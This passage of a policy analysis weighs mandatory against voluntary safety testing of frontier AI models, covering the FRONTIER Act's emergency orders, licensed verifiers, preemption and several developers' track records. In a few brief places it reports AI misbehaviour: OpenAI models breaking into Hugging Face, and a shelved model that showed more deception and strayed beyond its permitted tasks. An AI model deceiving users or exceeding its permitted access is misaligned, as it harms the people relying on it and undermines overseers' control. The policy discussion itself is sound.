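The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed of these proposals. It would require every frontier developer to publish its risk assessments by the time it releases a model and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer would also have to publish a framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. The bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation and, unlike California's law, explicitly counts each day as a new violation.

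The very largest developers would also need an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It would have access to a company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. Unlike Illinois's auditors, who check whether a company kept its promises, these verifiers would judge whether the promises were good enough.

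The bill considers a model's safeguards adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard would be hard to apply. Suppose a hypothetical model produces $20 billion of benefits a year and adds a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. At $13 million per life, roughly the value US transport officials use, the expected cost is $13 billion, so the model passes. It would fail if the chance were 1 in 5,000, because the expected cost would then be $26 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a pandemic accurately enough to distinguish these two cases.

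The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's answers, which would close the distillation gap for that model.

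The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which may be an easier standard to meet than "imminent" suggests. A model that could help a terrorist today arguably presents such a risk even if no one is planning an attack. Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's draft instead requires a judge's approval before the government can act. Judicial approval protects companies better against a mistaken or political order, but it could take too long if a dangerous model were days from release.

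The bill would let the secretary stop a model before release but would not give the government the right to test it first. Officials would depend on verifiers, incident reports and the developers' own summaries. Only the largest companies would have verifiers, which would have to notify the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers: transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought an earlier draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but the July bill sets no end date for the override. If the bill displaced Illinois's audits before federal verifiers were ready, developers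 could face less outside checking for a year or more.

The sponsors say they want to regulate only developers whose models could cause a catastrophe. One of them, Representative Scott Franklin, said the bill concerns only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a House Democrat was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models. A committee vote might not have advanced the bill quickly, since Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

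### The case for compulsion

Supporters of mandatory testing argue that developers who test carefully lose business to those who don't. Suppose two developers have equally good models ready, and each would need six more weeks to test thoroughly whether its model could help with weapons. If one waits while the other releases, $200 million of business moves to the one that released. Each company therefore does better by releasing, whatever the other does. But if both release, neither gains any business, and the public gets two poorly tested models. If a law made both wait, neither would lose business to the other.

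Anthropic made a similar argument when it loosened its policy in February 2026. A company that wanted no rules at all would have little reason to invent this excuse, and Anthropic has since drafted a law that would bind both it and its rivals.

Companies also judge their own products' test results. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's second bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Even without lying, a developer can let this conflict of interest affect the outcome by stopping a test after ten attempts or deciding that an ambiguous result is reassuring.

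A voluntary system also leaves out companies that decline to join, which may be the ones that most need checking. Even careful companies' policies have gaps. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has no cyber threshold. A law can apply the same minimum requirements to every company above a scope threshold.

Mandatory testing also requires penalties large enough to make companies comply. Over a year, the minimum fine would be $36.5 million under Warner's July bill and $365 million under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, while the FRONTIER Act's maximum for defying an emergency order would be $3.65 billion. A company might choose to pay the smallest of these fines rather than comply, since it is less than 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion.

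A clear law could also protect developers from improvised government pressure, and a company might reasonably prefer a strict rule if it can plan for it. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach" to frontier AI, citing a Commerce Department export-control directive from June 12. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both limit the government to one procedure for stopping a model because of a catastrophic risk.

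### The case for voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that the tests aren't good enough to put into law. A cyber test that looked demanding when Congress began debating a bill could be saturated before the bill became law. In biology, better test scores did not lead to a clear improvement in the laboratory, so a law that relied on written tests might block harmless models or approve dangerous ones. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, opposed the state's SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that the safety standards it depended on did not yet exist.

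Measurement problems are a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but a weaker reason to let companies skip testing. Developers already rely on these imperfect tests when they decide whether to release models, so the same tests can also inform an official's decision. A law could require developers to use the best available method and update it every few months.

Regulators are also slow. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and give developers a year to publish their frameworks. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at the UK's Zero Energy range, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it. Several advances of this size could occur before a regulator finished its first rule.

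Compulsion could also make companies less helpful. Officials can demand a copy of a model, but a good test also requires engineers who know which tools and prompts get the most out of it. Anthropic and government nuclear specialists built a classifier together because both sides wanted it to work. A company that expects a high score to delay its release has a reason to give testers as little help as possible. But a voluntary program faces the same problem once its results have consequences. Companies may cooperate well only if they are promised that nothing will happen after a bad result, which limits the value of their cooperation.

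Large companies may also shape compulsory rules to suit themselves. A $20 million testing program is a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up with $50 million. Big developers also have more influence over what the rules require. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the administration's testing framework in July and submitted edits, according to Fortune. That framework is voluntary, so the example counts against both voluntary and compulsory testing. Companies can capture a voluntary program as easily as a compulsory one, and fewer outsiders may notice.

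Exempting small companies, as most of these bills do, reduces their burden but leaves gaps in coverage. The best compromise is probably for the government to pay for testing smaller companies' models that have dangerous abilities. The federal testing program in the Hawley–Blumenthal approach suits this better than having each developer hire its own evaluator.

Cruz has long been one of the strongest critics of mandatory testing. Reporting on an earlier hearing, IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, wrote that he considered even testing regimes unnecessary at best and compared official guidance on good practice to "something out of Orwell". By September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that could block models, so his objections to Warner's bill were narrower. He said it gave the new board and the Commerce Department too much authority, did nothing about conflicting state laws, and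 could hold the United States back in its race with China.

AISI put the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at four to seven months on cyber tasks, so delaying an American company's model for the full 45-day window would use up between a fifth and a little over a third of that lead. The actual delay would usually be shorter, because officials could test a model while the company finished its own checks. Compulsory testing in the United States cannot stop a foreign developer from releasing untested weights that Americans could download, though it can give some warning of this.

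### How companies have acted on their own

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after its own tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, roughly whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

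This is good evidence that a company under intense competitive pressure can give up a release without a government order, but weaker evidence that it would do so to prevent misuse. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions would harm the developer's paying customers. When a model helps a criminal attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the developer, so the company has less commercial reason to prevent it.

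OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a closer test because the danger was misuse. The company added safeguards and released the model within weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay in November, also to strengthen safeguards against hacking, is the best example for the voluntary side. Each company decided for itself how much delay was enough. Outsiders also learn more about releases that companies stop than about worrying results they explain away, so a few public delays cannot show how often self-regulation works.

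On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this. The Associated Press reported that, according to Korbak, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He considered talking to METR part of his job. The researchers also feared that company communications about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

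There is too little public evidence to tell who is right. OpenAI may have been responding to a real breach, and mishandling details of dangerous capabilities can cause harm. But the case shows how much a voluntary evaluator depends on the company's permission. Employees who don't know what they can tell an evaluator will probably tell it less, even if the company never meant to silence them.

A law could reduce this uncertainty by defining what an evaluator can ask and what staff can answer. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a right to speak to employees, subject to narrow confidentiality rules. But the bill has no whistleblower protections, so an employee who approached a verifier first would have to rely on other laws for protection. OpenAI's November agreement with METR and three other assessors suggests that the company was still willing to let outsiders in despite the dispute. The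 agreement would be more reassuring if it stated publicly which conversations are safe for employees.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises. At the 2024 Seoul summit, developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, but according to METR, several signatories still had none in December 2025. xAI published a draft in February and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company said it was honoring them.

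These companies broke no law and paid no fine. Still, frameworks of this kind did not exist before September 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards their policies called for. Voluntary commitments seem to work fairly well for companies that already want to keep them and least well for those that don't. The first real test of the White House accord will be its December 31 deadline.

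### Too high, too vague, or both

TechSpot considers the trigger in Anthropic's draft too high, joking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently "isn't really a problem". Other critics object that the trigger is vague. Opponents of SB 1047 complained in 2024 that developers could not know in advance what would count as an "unreasonable" risk of a catastrophe, and a trigger based on what a model "could" cause raises the same difficulty.

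Both complaints are partly right. Suppose one model would lead to 20 cyberattacks a year, each doing $900 million of damage, while a second has a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of causing one attack that does $2 billion. The first adds $18 billion of expected harm a year and the second $20,000. Yet only the second could cause a single incident above $1 billion, so a judge who read the $1 billion trigger literally might block the second model and allow the first.

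Lowering the thresholds to ten deaths or $100 million would cover the first model but would not define how likely the harm must be. A clearer rule would also specify a probability and count related attacks together, but a judge would still have to settle disputes that experts cannot. If Heron completed a cyber range in four of ten attempts, the Commerce Department would have to argue that the result implied a billion-dollar attack. The developer's lawyers would reply that the range had no defenders and that ten attempts prove little.

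TechSpot's summary of the draft also mentions biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. If the draft omits them too, a model that helped with a chemical attack on a subway might not meet the trigger, regardless of how many people died.

### Starting without an agreed threshold

A government can start examining models before it has the standard it would need to block one fairly. Under Warner's July bill, for example, a new board would work out which capabilities pose a serious risk while the NSA gained access to new models. The bill's weakness is that the duty to provide access applies only to models that have, or could acquire, dangerous abilities. The board would have to meet within 120 days but would have no deadline for deciding what those abilities were. Until it decided, a developer could argue that its model was not covered.

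A scope threshold based on computing power would avoid that argument. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations could give officials access and report its tests in the same form. Officials could then set capability thresholds using results from many models instead of guessing. The work would be substantial but manageable. If each review took one team 45 days, reviewing 30 models a year would take four teams.

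Access alone is not enough, because officials who found a serious danger could only ask the company to wait. They might resort to informal threats, which would be worse for the company and harder for the public to check. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop a model but would not give the government early access to it. Combining Warner's access with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would fix both problems if the secretary had to give written reasons and a court could review them quickly.

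The combination would work better for hacking than for biological weapons, because both 45 days and the June order's 30 days are too short for a laboratory trial. Officials would need access to earlier versions of a model during development.
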